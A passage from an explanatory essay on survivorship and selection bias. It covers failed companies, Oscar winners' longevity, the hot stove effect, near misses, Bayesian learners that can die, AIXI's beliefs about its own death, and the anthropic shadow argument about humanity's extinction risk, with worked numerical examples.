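A manager who visits the survivors will find that the bold companies earn almost 8 points more, and will adopt a practice that lowers earnings by 5 points on average and bankrupts two companies in five. Asking the survivors for more detail will not help much, because even if they describe truthfully what they did and how well it went, the manager will not hear from the companies that did the same and failed.

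We can infer the direction of the error from Denrell's argument, but its size depends on how risky a practice is and how many of the failures are missing. Researchers sometimes try to correct for missing failures with the economist James Heckman's method, which models each case's chance of survival and then adjusts the results. When Carhart and colleagues tried it on their funds, they found that a wrong model of survival could be a serious problem. Finding the failed companies is safer, and even with only a count of bankruptcies under each practice, the manager in the example would have seen the danger.

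### Actors and patients who lived long enough to qualify

In medicine the same error can appear even when nobody is missing from the data. It arises when researchers group people by something that happens later in life, because a person has to live long enough for it to happen.

Donald Redelmeier and Sheldon Singh compared Oscar-winning actors with less successful peers in *Survival in Academy Award–Winning Actors and Actresses* (2001) and reported that the winners lived almost four years longer. But an actor who won at 60 would have been in the other group if he or she had died at 50. The analysis counted the years before the award as part of the winners' survival, even though no winner could have died during those years. Epidemiologists call this immortal time bias.

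An award with no effect can produce a large gap in this way. Suppose that, of 1,000 actors, 200 die at 50 and 800 die at 80, and that a jury gives a prize at random to half of those alive at 60. The 400 winners all live to 80. The other 600 include the 200 who die at 50, so they live to 70 on average, and the prize seems to add ten years of life.

The remedy is to count each winner as a non-winner until the day of the award. Alligon and colleagues made the same correction for people who came under observation late. In the example, the comparison then starts at 60 and the gap disappears. In *Do Oscar Winners Live Longer than Less Successful Peers?* (2006), Marie-Pierre Sylvestre, Ella Huszti and James Hanley reanalysed the real data with methods that avoid the error. The winners' advantage shrank to about one year and was no longer statistically significant.

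The same problem arises with patients waiting for a transplant. A simple comparison counts deaths on the waiting list as deaths without a transplant, though some of those patients would have had the operation if they had lived another month. A fair comparison counts every patient's waiting time as time without a transplant, including that of patients who later receive one.

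## What learners conclude from bad outcomes they live through

Nobody dies on route A, but travellers who give it up after one bad fall can badly misjudge its injury rate, which is 30%. Suppose 1,000 people each walk it until their first injury, then give it up for good. Someone hurt on the first journey will estimate the injury rate at 100%, and someone hurt on the fourth will estimate it at 25%. These estimates average about 52%, and roughly two in three people think the route is more dangerous than it is. The data themselves are sound, since pooling everyone's journeys gives 1,000 injuries in about 3,333 journeys, which is the true 30%.

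### The hot stove effect

Learners tend to avoid whatever has gone badly for them, so they correct impressions that are too good but not ones that are too bad. Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, call this the hot stove effect, after Mark Twain's cat, which burns itself on a hot stove lid and afterwards avoids cold ones too. If an employer's first recruit from a university is unusually good, the employer hires more people from there and learns that the first was untypical. If the first recruit is unusually bad, the employer hires elsewhere and never finds out that this recruit was untypical.

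Denrell and March show that the effect works especially against risky and new alternatives. A risky alternative is more likely to disappoint early by chance because its results vary widely, and a new one may go badly at first because the learner has not practiced it. Learners who adapt slowly or remember poorly suffer less from the effect, but they also stay longer with alternatives that really are bad.

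Researchers have found behaviour that fits this account. *Hot Stove Effect*, Denrell's overview of the research, describes a study by Dittmar and Duchin of executives who had worked at companies that went bankrupt or suffered other financial shocks. These executives later borrowed and invested less than others did. The finding is only suggestive, because they may have become too wary or may have learned something true about debt. Denrell also cites work on trust, in which people who wrongly distrust others avoid them and so never discover the mistake.

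### Two draws, then one or ten

Denrell (2024), in *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs*, shows that the effect appears even when a learner samples less after a bad start without giving up completely. In his main example, a learner draws two payoffs from a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. If they average more than 0, the learner draws ten more, and otherwise only one more. The learner's final belief is the plain average of all the draws.

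Suppose the first two draws average +1, so they add up to 2. The next ten should add nothing on average, so the expected final belief is 2/12, or about 0.17. If the first two average −1, the learner makes only one more draw, and the expected final belief is −2/3. Both starts were equally far from the truth, but the bad one has four times as much effect on the expected final belief.

Good starts average 0.564 and bad starts −0.564. Later draws pull these averages toward 0, to 0.564 × 2/12 = 0.094 after a good start and −0.564 × 2/3 = −0.376 after a bad one. The two kinds of start are equally likely, so the average belief is (0.094 − 0.376)/2 = −0.141, although the true value is 0.

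Denrell reports that 58.7% of the final averages are negative (an exact calculation gives 58.5%). About 37% of learners with a good start end up with a negative average, while only 20% of those with a bad start end up with a positive one.

He proves that the average belief is too low for any distribution of payoffs, provided that a better start always leads to a larger second sample. If learners instead sample more after a bad start, the average belief is too high. For example, an inspector who takes extra readings of a product's quality whenever the first ones are poor will overrate it on average. In both cases the error fades if the learner keeps sampling.

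Statisticians meet the same problem in experiments that change as results come in. Nie, Tian and colleagues (2017), in *Why Adaptively Collected Data Have Negative Bias*, give the example of a clinical trial that assigns more patients to treatments that look promising early on. They prove that, under natural conditions, each treatment's average observed effect tends to be lower than its true effect, and they propose a correction.

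The learners' mistake may come from using a plain average, which ignores how few draws some beliefs rest on. Denrell therefore also considers Bayesian learners, who take the amount of evidence into account. The alternatives now have different true values, drawn from a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the learners know this distribution. Their final beliefs average exactly 0, as the true values do, because a Bayesian who could predict which way the next evidence would move a belief would already have moved it.

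Even so, 53.4% of these learners come to believe that their alternative is worse than average. The share rises to 57.7% when the payoffs have a standard deviation of 5. (Denrell calls the 5 a variance, but a variance of 5 would give 55.9%.) Learners with a bad start have less evidence, so their beliefs stay closer to 0, while the beliefs of those with a good start can become more extreme. The average can then be 0 even though most beliefs are below it, as when 60 people believe −2 and 40 believe +3.

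### When a bad start is fatal

If one rule changes so that learners die when their first two draws average less than 0, every survivor has had a good start and made ten more draws. The survivors' beliefs therefore average about +0.094, and 63% of survivors overestimate the payoff. They process their evidence exactly as before, but their average error is now positive instead of negative.

A bad start may also kill only some of the learners and leave the rest wary:

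| After a bad start | Average belief of those alive (truth: 0) |
|---|---|
| All live and make ten more draws | 0 |
| All live and make one more draw | −0.141 |
| Half die, the rest make one more draw | −0.063 |
| Three-quarters die, the rest make one more draw | 0 |
| All die | +0.094 |

A bad start changes a belief four times as much as a good one, so when three-quarters die, one wary survivor offsets four confident ones and the errors cancel. A correct average belief therefore doesn't show that the learners have avoided either error.

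Learners thus tend to become too wary of harm they can survive, because they stop collecting the evidence that would correct them, while survivors of harm that kills others tend to be too confident, because the learners with the worst experience did not survive. The first error depends on learners sampling less after bad results, and the second on survivors taking their own records at face value. A survivor who knew the rule could remove the second error by ignoring the first two draws and averaging the other ten.

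Further experience helps the survivors here only because the danger ends after two draws. Suppose instead that the learners make all their draws in pairs and that any pair averaging less than 0 is fatal. Only one learner in 64 survives six pairs. Every pair in a survivor's record averages more than 0, and the survivors' beliefs average 0.564 however many draws they make.

Survivors may also be slow to learn from later losses, since all of them began well. *Confidence Freeze* (2026) describes an experiment in which participants overall switched strategy 35% of the time after one loss and 51% after two in a row. The increase was less steep among people who had often succeeded early on. Nobody in the experiment risked anything like death, but if real survivors behave the same way, their overconfidence will last longer than the model implies.

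### How people read a near miss

A near miss is an event that could have been fatal but was not. Someone who has one and is unhurt has no injury to make them wary. Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley, who study decisions about risk, have run a series of experiments to test whether people treat near misses as warnings or as successes.

In the first study in *How near-misses influence decision making under risk* (Dillon and Tinsley, 2008), students and NASA employees and contractors rated the manager of a project that ended in success, a near miss or failure. They rated the manager about as highly after a near miss as after a success, but their ratings after a failure were significantly different. An organisation that judges its managers this way will reward some of them for being lucky.

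The second set of studies tested whether a near miss changes what people do next. In one experiment, Dillon and Tinsley gave two groups the same data on past failures, and one group also read a paragraph about a near miss. People with near-miss information were more likely to choose the riskier option. They felt the risk was lower, although they had not necessarily lowered their estimate of the probability of failure. If they had not lowered it, telling them the correct probability would not be enough to change their behaviour.

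Dillon, Tinsley and Cronin (2011) extended the work to natural disasters in *Why Near-Miss Events Can Decrease an Individual's Protective Response to Hurricanes*, again with hypothetical scenarios. They asked members of the public and professional risk experts how much flood insurance they would buy. Those who, in the scenario, had escaped flood damage by chance chose less insurance than those who had not, and Newswise reports that in some cases they chose none. People who had escaped a disaster by luck were also less willing to evacuate before a hurricane. The experts made the same choices as the public.

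The effect of a near miss depends a good deal on how people interpret it. Dillon, in *Close encounters*, distinguishes "resilient" near misses, which people see as disasters they avoided, from "vulnerable" ones, which they see as disasters that almost happened. Dillon and Tinsley (2015), in *Near-miss events, risk messages, and decision making*, compared three groups facing a hurricane threat. One group read about an earlier near miss that did no harm, another about a near miss with obvious bad consequences, and the third about no near miss. The first group was less likely to take protective measures than either of the others. It was also more optimistic in general, though no more inclined to take risks, and the researchers found that this optimism helped explain the difference.

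In *Construal level theory and risky decision making following near-miss events*, Kirshner (2021) offers another explanation, that people neglect base rates. They give too much weight to the details of the case in front of them and too little to how often such cases end badly.

Evidence from real disasters is more mixed. Dillon describes a study by Kirstin Dow and Susan Cutter of two hurricanes in 1996. Many people in South Carolina evacuated before Hurricane Bertha, which struck North Carolina instead. When Hurricane Fran approached later that year, the earlier false alarm played only a minor part in their decisions. By contrast, *Freezing-Rain Experience and Household Preparedness* describes a study of California's 1989 Loma Prieta earthquake. Residents who had suffered little damage tended to expect little harm from later shocks.

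### When an escape is evidence of safety

The Loma Prieta residents' conclusion had some support. Aftershocks are usually weaker than the main earthquake, so a house's survival of the main earthquake is evidence that it will survive them. The residents could still have been wrong if the first shock had weakened the building, just as a second hit may be more dangerous to an aircraft than the first.

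A near miss can provide two kinds of evidence. It shows that the danger occurs, which should make people more worried, and it may show that something can withstand the danger, which should make them less worried. Imagine a coast that severe storms threaten either one year in ten or one year in fifty, with both rates equally probable beforehand. Half the storms turn away by chance. A storm that strikes wrecks a given house with a probability of either 50% or 10%, and these are also equally probable beforehand. The owner can then update on one year's events:

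| What the owner has seen | Chance of a storm threat next year | Chance that a strike wrecks the house | Chance of losing the house next year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 6% | 30% | 0.90% |
| A year without a storm | 5.8% | 30% | 0.87% |
| A storm that turned away | 8.7% | 30% | 1.30% |
| A storm that struck and left the house standing | 8.7% | 24% | 1.05% |

A homeowner who feels safer because a storm turned away is mistaken. The storm didn't test the house, and it gives the owner reason to think storms are more common than before. An owner whose house withstood a storm is right to trust the house more, but should still think a loss next year is more likely than before, because storms now seem more common. Both owners therefore have a reason to buy more insurance. If another storm is already approaching, how often storms come no longer matters, and the owner of the tested house can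 reasonably be a little less willing to leave.

These changes are large because the owner started out knowing so little. If records of thousands of similar houses had already established the probabilities, one escape should barely change them. The participants in the 2008 experiment who had data on past failures were closer to this position, so one near miss gave them little reason to take more risk. The calculation also assumes that the owner would have lived to see the house destroyed. If the owner would have died, it raises the same puzzle as the case of the traveller who had survived the third route five times.

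Organisations can learn more than a single owner because they can count near misses across many projects. Tinsley writes that many man-made disasters, if not most, follow near misses. That is a good reason to investigate near misses, but to know how often they lead to disaster, we would also need to count the ones that led to nothing, and people have less reason to record those.

Even a careful organisation can count only the near misses that somebody recognises. BYU News' *What your company can learn from NASA's tragedies* describes research that Madsen co-authored on problems during uncrewed NASA missions between 1989 and 2010. Staff were more likely to recognise near misses when leaders stressed safety over goals such as efficiency, or stressed the project's importance. A rise in reported near misses may therefore mean that staff are noticing more of them, not that missions have become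 more dangerous.

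## What a learner that can die comes to believe about its own risk

The traveller who has survived the third route five times could defend either 25% or 50% as the probability that it is deadly. One way to decide is to imagine many learners in her position and count the survivors.

Suppose 2,000 learners each live in a separate world. In half of the worlds, nothing can kill the learner. In the other half, the learner has a 10% chance of dying at each step, but until it dies, everything looks exactly as it does in the safe worlds. The learners know all this, but not which kind of world they are in.

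After 20 steps, all 1,000 safe learners are alive, along with about 122 of the exposed ones, since 0.9²⁰ is about 0.122. A survivor who applies Bayes' rule therefore puts the probability that it is safe at 1,000/1,122, or about 89%. An exposed learner has a 10% chance of dying at the next step, and the survivor has an 11% chance of being exposed, so it puts its own chance of dying at that step at about 1.1%.

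| Steps survived | Exposed learners left | Survivor's probability of being exposed | Survivor's probability of dying next |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 50% | 5.0% |
| 5 | 590 | 37% | 3.7% |
| 10 | 349 | 26% | 2.6% |
| 20 | 122 | 11% | 1.1% |
| 40 | 15 | 1.5% | 0.15% |
| 60 | 2 | 0.2% | 0.02% |

The stated risk of 1.1% is calibrated over all the survivors, because about 12 of the 1,122 will die at the next step. But all 12 will come from the 122 exposed learners, whose hazard is still 10%, about nine times the stated risk.

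Demographers know this pattern well. *Heterogeneity's Ruses* (Vaupel and Yashin, 1985) notes that former smokers relapse less often the longer they have gone without smoking. Each person's resolve may grow stronger, but the group could equally be a mixture of people with a constant high risk and people with a constant low one. In that case, those at high risk relapse first, so the average risk among those still not smoking falls although nobody's own risk has changed.

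The count also answers the traveller's question. If 1,000 people walk a harmless route five times and another 1,000 walk one that kills 20% per journey, all 1,000 survive the harmless route and about 328 survive the deadly one. A quarter of the survivors have therefore been on a deadly route, and a survivor who stayed at 50% would be wrong about the group. The innkeeper's reasoning does not carry over to the traveller, because most people on a deadly route never finish a fifth journey. She could not have observed her own death, but that doesn't change the count. (People still disagree about whether the same reasoning applies to humanity's own record.)

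### Calibrated for whom

Calibration is a weak requirement. *On Individual Risk* (2014) gives the example of a forecaster who says there is a 50% chance of rain every day in a place where wet and dry days alternate. This forecaster is calibrated over all days but not over the odd days alone, when it always rains. The 122 exposed survivors are like the odd days, except that a forecaster can identify the odd days from a calendar. Every survivor has the same record of 20 steps without a death, so no learner can tell which group it belongs to.

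*Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (2017) proposes that we should expect a predictor to be calibrated only on groups that it could have identified efficiently from its data. The survivors meet that standard, but this does not help the 122.

Correct updating can go this wrong only so often. In *How likely am I to be misled?*, the philosopher Alexander Pruss (2012) considers someone who gives a true hypothesis a probability of 50% and then runs an experiment whose likelihoods they know. The chance that they end up giving the truth a probability of p or less is at most p/(1−p). An exposed learner that survives 20 steps puts the probability that it is exposed at 10.8%. The limit is then 0.108/0.892, or 12.2%, which is exactly the share of exposed learners that survive, so survival misleads exposed learners as often as the limit allows.

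The explanation depends on the likelihood of the evidence in a safe world divided by its likelihood in an exposed one. Polson and Zantedeschi (2026), in *E-Values, Bayes Risk, Dual Role of Markov's Inequality*, derive the limit from the fact that such a ratio averages 1 when the hypothesis in the denominator is true. A quantity that is never negative and averages 1 can reach 8, for example, at most one time in eight. Exposed learners that die have a ratio of 0, because no learner dies in a safe world. The 12.2% that live must account for the whole average, so their ratio is 1/0.122, or about 8.2. The event that proves the other 878 learners were exposed also kills them.

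### An agent that considers every computable world

These learners had only two hypotheses. In *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016) examined what happens when the learner is AIXI, an idealised agent that Marcus Hutter proposed in 2000 and that no computer could run exactly. At each step, AIXI takes an action and receives a percept, made up of an observation and a reward. It starts with some belief in every environment that a computer program could generate, giving more weight to those with shorter programs, and updates these weights by Bayes' rule. It chooses the action with the highest expected future reward.

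Nothing in AIXI's world can destroy it, because it has no body there. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, compare it to a person playing a video game, who watches the screen and presses buttons but isn't inside the game. Martin and colleagues therefore define death as the end of percepts. An agent that receives no percept can take no further action.

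This definition uses an oddity in the theory. Each environment gives probabilities to the possible next percepts, and these may add up to less than 1. The theory has to allow this because some programs stop producing output, and no algorithm can find and exclude them all. Martin and colleagues interpret the shortfall as the probability of death:

L = 1 − (sum of the probabilities of all possible next percepts)

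Suppose an environment gives sunshine a probability of 60% and rain 30%. Then L, the probability of death, is 10%. The "normalised" version of any such environment divides each probability by their sum, here 0.9, which gives sunshine a probability of 66.7%, rain 33.3% and death zero. Survivors of the lethal environment see twice as much sunshine as rain, as they would in the normalised one.

### Why survival only ever reassures

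Martin and colleagues prove that an agent's belief in the lethal environment can never rise relative to its belief in the normalised version (their Theorem 10). By Bayes' rule, each new percept multiplies the odds between the two by the ratio of its likelihoods. For sunshine that is 0.6/0.667, or 0.9, and for rain it is 0.3/0.333, again 0.9. The ratio is the same for every percept, because normalising divided them all by the same number:

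odds of lethal to normalised, after a step = odds before × (1 − L)

Since 1 − L is never more than 1, each step the learner survives lowers the odds, or leaves them unchanged if the step carried no risk. After 20 steps at 10% risk, the odds are 0.122 times their starting value, as they were for the 2,000 learners. Only death could have raised the odds, and Martin and colleagues call this an observation selection effect, a filter on evidence that arises because someone must exist to observe it.

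The theorem compares an environment only with its own normalised version, so AIXI can still raise its estimate of the risk of dying. If lethal environments smell of gas more often than most safe ones do, a smell of gas is evidence of danger. But AIXI also considers an environment that smells of gas just as often as the lethal ones and never kills, and the smell is not evidence against it.

A learner that has watched others die can also come to doubt that it shares their risk. Suppose a traveller knows from the gatekeeper's ledger that route B kills 20% of travellers per journey, but thinks there is a one-in-a-million chance that she alone is protected. Each journey she survives multiplies the odds that she is protected by 1/0.8, or 1.25, so after 62 journeys she thinks she is about as likely to be protected as not. Her estimate would be right if one traveller in a million really were protected.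 Only about one unprotected traveller in a million survives 62 journeys, so about half of those who got that far would be protected.

The belief can change what an agent does. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) describes an environment with a safe action that pays 1 and a perilous action that pays 2 but has a 50% chance of ending everything before it pays. Rewards count for half as much with each step, so always choosing the safe action is worth 1 in total and always choosing the perilous one is worth 2/3. In the normalised version, the perilous action never kills, and always choosing it is worth 2. An agent unsure which version is true will choose the perilous action if it gives the normalised one more than a 25% chance, and each time it survives, it will have more reason to choose that action again.

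Experts disagree about whether missing probability should count as death. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, call its use "primarily a technical trick" and say that nothing depends on the interpretation. Wyeth and Hutter know of no strong arguments that the missing probability tends to match a chance of death, and suggest treating it as total ignorance about what comes next. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) keeps the older interpretation, in which an agent that stops acting has ceased to exist.

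This dispute affects how we interpret AIXI's initial estimate of its own risk, since a program that gets stuck in a loop doesn't obviously represent a world that kills the agent. It matters much less for Theorem 10, because Martin and colleagues show that a reward-maximising agent behaves the same way if we replace the missing probability with an explicit trap that gives zero reward forever. The probabilities then add up to 1, and an agent outside the trap has still seen only evidence that favours the safe version. The result for the 2,000 learners didn't depend on missing probability either.

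### What happens in the limit

Martin and colleagues also prove (Theorem 11) that if AIXI's true environment is computable and can kill it, AIXI's estimate of its risk of dying, given the actions it takes, goes to zero as the number of steps goes to infinity. This happens "with probability 1" under the true environment and, they say, whatever the true risk.

Under a constant hazard, a claim about what a learner believes after infinitely many steps has little value, because the probability of surviving that long is zero. At 10% per step, 10% of learners die at the first step, 9% at the second, 8.1% at the third, and so on, and these shares add up to 100%. Wyeth and Hutter prove that any environment where a learner can die divides its probability in exactly one way between histories that end and histories that never do. Here the histories that end get all of it.

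The proof has the same problem. It sums the squared differences between AIXI's predictions and those of the normalised environment, each weighted by the probability of surviving to that step, and shows that the total is finite. This is meant to establish that the differences shrink to zero, but with a 10% hazard the weights shrink by a tenth at every step, so the total would be finite even if AIXI's predictions never improved.

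A simpler and more useful result in the same paper, Theorem 9, shows that in a computable environment that cannot kill, AIXI's estimate of its risk goes to zero with probability 1. The normalised environment is computable and cannot kill. If the hazard does not depend on what has happened so far, survivors of the lethal environment see exactly what they would have seen in the normalised one. At a late enough step, nearly all the survivors will therefore estimate their risk as close to zero, however few of them there are. The bottom row of the table shows the start of this, where two of the 1,000 exposed learners are left and both estimate a 10% risk at 0.02%.

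In some environments learners can live forever. Suppose the hazard starts at 10% and halves at every step. About 81% of learners then never die, and their estimate of the risk goes to zero, as does the risk itself. The risk almost certainly goes to zero for any learner that lives forever, because a learner whose hazards add up to infinity eventually dies with probability 1, and hazards with a finite sum must shrink to zero.

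So Theorem 11 does not imply that an agent can live forever under a lasting danger while convinced that it is safe. The mistaken agents all die if the danger lasts, and when agents do live forever, their confidence is eventually right. Pruss similarly concludes from his inequality that someone who updates correctly, with the right likelihoods, cannot be certain to converge on a falsehood. An exposed learner has at most a 1 in 99 chance of ever assigning its own exposure a probability of 1% or less.

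### Actions the agent never tries

AIXI may become almost sure that it will live forever without concluding that it cannot die. Martin and colleagues illustrate this with an agent that can either stay where it is, which is always safe, or jump off a cliff, which is always fatal. The agent never jumps. While it stays put, its chance of dying is 0 even in the lethal environment, so its odds between that environment and the normalised version, where the jump isn't fatal, never change. If it began with a 30% belief that the jump would kill it, it would still have that belief after a million steps.

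The fear is justified in this example, but it would last just as long if it were not. Leike and Hutter construct a "dogmatic prior" for any computable policy (a rule for choosing actions). The prior gives most of the initial belief to an environment that behaves normally while the agent follows the policy but gives zero reward forever once it deviates. Like the trap, this is as bad as death for an agent whose only goal is reward.

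Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1 and AIXI gives this environment a 99% chance. Deviating can then earn at most about 0.01 per step on average, so AIXI will stick to the policy as long as it expects to earn more than that. Nothing it sees while following the policy will weaken its belief that deviation is punished, because those observations are equally likely either way. Leike and Hutter note that AIXI learns to predict the value of the actions it takes, but generally not the value of those it doesn't.

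AIXI can be too wary of an action from the start, without the bad experience that makes a learner wary in the hot stove effect. It can also be too confident about a danger it faces every day.

### Whether the survivors have made a mistake

Many people feel that the 122 exposed survivors reasoned badly by treating their own survival as evidence. We can test this by scoring each survivor on the squared gap between the probability it assigns to being exposed and the truth, which is 1 if it is exposed and 0 if it is safe. Lower scores are better.

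| | Updated on survival (10.8%) | Ignored survival (50%) |
|---|---|---|
| The 122 exposed survivors | 0.79 | 0.25 |
| The 1,000 safe survivors | 0.01 | 0.25 |
| All survivors | 0.10 | 0.25 |

Ignoring survival would have helped the exposed but hurt everyone else by more in total. For the survivors as a whole, no single estimate is more accurate than 10.8%. In *Epistemic utilities and death*, Pruss (2026) proves a general version of this result. If someone cares about the accuracy of their beliefs only while they are alive, and takes being alive into account when they update, they never expect to do better by adopting other beliefs. Pruss had first suspected that this might fail when death is random. His proof assumes that people who are alive can tell that they are, which he admits is not true of sleepers.

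The updating is therefore correct, but it gives a surviving learner no reason to stop. Its estimate of the risk only falls, so if nothing else changes, a learner that accepted a 5% risk at the first step will also accept every later step. A cautious learner can also become willing to continue. Suppose the learners would refuse any risk above 2%, but something forces them to take the first 14 steps. The survivors' estimate is then just under 1.9%, so all of them would choose to go on, including about 229 who still face a 10% hazard.

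A wrong starting assumption does more damage. Suppose 1,800 of the 2,000 learners were exposed from the start, but all of them still assumed that half were. After 20 steps there would be 200 safe survivors and about 219 exposed ones, and the average risk at the next step would be 5.2%. The survivors would still estimate 1.1%, so they would no longer be calibrated even as a group. They could not detect the error from their histories, because each would have lived through the same 20 uneventful steps as before.

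The survivors could correct the mistake if someone told them that only 419 of the 2,000 learners were left. An exposed learner has an 87.8% chance of dying within 20 steps, so 1,581 deaths imply that about 1,800 learners were exposed. The survivors could then raise their estimate of the risk to 5.2%. This would still be only about half the true risk for the 219 exposed survivors, because no survivor can tell from the number of deaths which kind of world it is in.

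## Does humanity's survival hide the risks it has faced?

Humanity can never find a catastrophe that killed everyone in its own past, because nobody would be left to find it. The mortal learners had the same problem, and a count of 2,000 of them showed that the survivors were right to treat survival as evidence of safety. But humanity has only one history, and some researchers have argued that it is a poor guide to the worst dangers.

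### The anthropic shadow

Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom argue in *Anthropic Shadow* (2010) that historical frequencies make the deadliest natural disasters look rarer than they are. They use the term "anthropic shadow" for the part of history that no observer could find, because its events would have left no observers.

Their example is an eruption like that of Toba, a supervolcano in Indonesia, about 74,000 years ago. Suppose such an eruption has a probability P of 50% in a given million years, and humanity has a probability Q of 10% of surviving it. Out of 1,000 possible histories, 500 have no eruption and 500 have one, which humanity survives in 50. People are therefore alive in 550 histories, and 50 of those, or 1 in 11, have an eruption in their past. In general, the share is

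PQ / (1 − P + PQ)

This is the formula for survivors from the first section, with "an eruption happened" as the feature X. The true probability of 1/2 is 5.5 times the 1/11 that survivors find. This ratio grows as eruptions become deadlier, and if nobody can survive one (Q = 0), survivors find no eruptions whatever P is. Ćirković and colleagues conclude that we should have "no confidence in historically based probability estimates" for events certain to extinguish humanity. Ćirković's earlier *Evolutionary Catastrophes and the Goldilocks Problem* (2007) notes that we can expect a large catastrophe tomorrow even though we cannot expect to find traces of one that happened yesterday.

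Ćirković and colleagues plot the size and age of known impact craters, and the chart has none that are both very large and recent. This gap may illustrate an anthropic shadow, but it is weak evidence for one. Very large impacts are rare and the recent past is short, so we would expect few or none in that period even if such impacts were harmless.

The argument applies only to hazards whose frequency we estimate mainly from Earth's own record, such as supervolcanoes and, to a large extent, asteroids. Astronomers can estimate the chance of a collision with a passing black hole by surveying nearby stars, an estimate that does not depend on Earth having escaped one.

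Physicists have also used Earth's survival to argue that particle colliders are safe. Piet Hut and Martin Rees pointed out in 1983 that cosmic rays with more energy than any collider could produce have struck the Earth and Moon for about 4.5 billion years without destroying them. Ćirković and colleagues reply that this should not reassure us, because nobody would be here to observe it if the Earth had been destroyed.

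### Two estimates that try to correct for it

In *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?*, Tegmark and Bostrom (2005) looked for evidence that is not biased by humanity's own survival. Such evidence is easy to find for some disasters. If stray black holes often swallowed planets, some of Earth's neighbouring planets would be missing, but none are.

The hard case is vacuum decay, a hypothetical change in the state of empty space that would spread at the speed of light and destroy everything it reached. Nobody could see it happen elsewhere, because the light from it would arrive at the same moment as the destruction. Tegmark and Bostrom therefore estimate the risk from when Earth formed, 9.1 billion years after the Big Bang. If vacuum decay struck each region of space once every billion years on average, a region's chance of still being intact would fall by a factor of 2.7 every billion years.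 Most observers would then live on planets that formed early.

Tegmark and Bostrom (2005) multiply the estimated number of habitable planets that form at each time t by e^(−t/τ), where τ is the average time between catastrophes, to calculate how often an observer would live on a planet as young as Earth. This would happen less than 5% of the time if τ is below 2.5 billion years, and less than 0.1% if it is below 1.1 billion. The result does not depend on how long observers take to evolve.

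Kent (2005), in *Planetary catastrophe risks cannot generally be inferred from the Earth's formation date*, objects that inferring risk from Earth's formation date works only for catastrophes that also stop planets from forming. An asteroid cannot destroy a planet that does not exist yet, so frequent asteroid strikes would not make observers' planets any older. In the extended version of their paper, Tegmark and Bostrom thank Kent for finding loopholes, and they rely on Earth's formation date only for vacuum decay, which would also stop planets from forming.

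*An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction* (Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall, 2019) starts from the fact that *Homo sapiens* has existed for at least 200,000 years. If the yearly extinction rate is a constant μ, the probability of surviving t years is e^(−μt).

| Yearly risk of extinction | Length of record | Chance of surviving that long |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 14,000 | 200,000 years (*Homo sapiens*) | about 1 in a million |
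| 1 in 87,000 | 200,000 years (*Homo sapiens*) | 10% |
| 1 in 870,000 | 2 million years (the genus *Homo*) | 10% |

They conclude that the yearly risk from natural causes is almost certainly below the first figure and probably below the others.

They then ask whether survivorship bias could have produced this long record, since a species needs time to develop the science to date its own fossils. If that step happens by chance at a constant rate, correcting for the bias raises the limits by less than a factor of two, however slow the rate. This is because a species facing a high risk of extinction can develop science only if it does so quickly. If species typically last 1,000 years and typically need a million to develop science, the few that succeed do so after about 1,000 years and find a much shorter record than ours.

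The correction is large only if science always takes nearly the same time to develop. If it took exactly 200,000 years, every species that developed science would have survived at least that long, however high its risk of extinction. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues think such fixed timing is implausible. Some communities in Africa were making art and advanced tools as early as 164,000 years ago, while such behaviour became widespread in Europe only about 45,000 years ago, so the timing can evidently vary a lot.

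They also compare their limits with evidence that depends less on our own survival. *Homo erectus* lasted over 1.7 million years, and fossil estimates put the typical extinction rate of mammal species at no more than about 1 in 560,000 a year. Archaeologists have found that people in South Africa thrived before and after the Toba eruption, and most other great apes show no sign of a collapse in numbers at the time. Both findings count against the suggestion by Ćirković and colleagues that Toba may have cut humanity to about 1,000 people, a narrow escape of the kind we would expect to find if we had been very lucky.

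### Thomas's reply

Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, argues that neither correction was needed. He accepts that surviving histories contain unusually few eruptions. But survival is also evidence that eruptions are rare, and he shows that the two effects cancel exactly.

A count of planets shows how. Suppose the chance of an eruption in each period is 1/2 on 100,000 planets and 1/11 on another 100,000, and that life on any of them has a 10% chance of surviving an eruption. After 11 periods:

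| | Eruption chance 1/2 | Eruption chance 1/11 |
|---|---|---|
| Planets at the start | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| Planets where life survives | 139 | 39,103 |
| Of those, planets with exactly one past eruption | 54 | 3,855 |

Very few inhabitants of the dangerous planets survive, and those who do find an eruption in about one period in 11, as Ćirković and colleagues calculated. Of the 3,909 planets whose inhabitants find exactly one eruption in 11 periods, about 99% have a true eruption chance of 1/11. If these inhabitants multiplied the frequency by 5.5 to correct for the anthropic shadow, nearly all of them would be wrong.

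The table also separates the two effects. Survival favours the lower chance by 281 to 1, since 39,103 of the safer planets survive and only 139 of the dangerous ones do. Among survivors, finding exactly one eruption favours the higher chance by 3.9 to 1, because 39% of those on dangerous planets find exactly one, compared with about 10% on safer planets. Dividing 281 by 3.9 leaves 72 to 1 in favour of the lower chance. Getting one head in 11 coin tosses favours a 1/11 chance of heads over a 1/2 chance by the same ratio.

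The match with the coin is exact. If p is the chance of an eruption and q the chance of surviving one, the probability of a particular record with k eruptions in n periods, all of which life survives, is

p^k × (1 − p)^(n−k) × q^k

Without the last factor, this is the formula for coin tosses. The last factor doesn't contain p, so it doesn't affect comparisons between values of p. Thomas imagines a man who tosses a coin while his dog watches. The dog sometimes barks at heads, but this time it stays quiet. Once the man has counted the heads, he learns nothing more about the coin from the dog's silence.

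*Anthropic Shadow* contains the same result, although its conclusion does not reflect it. In the paper's more general model, a series of disasters may strike, and the probability that there are observers who find k disasters in their past has the same form as the formula above. Using that probability to estimate the chance of a disaster gives the same answer as for a coin, however lethal the disasters are.

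### Where the factor of 5.5 goes wrong

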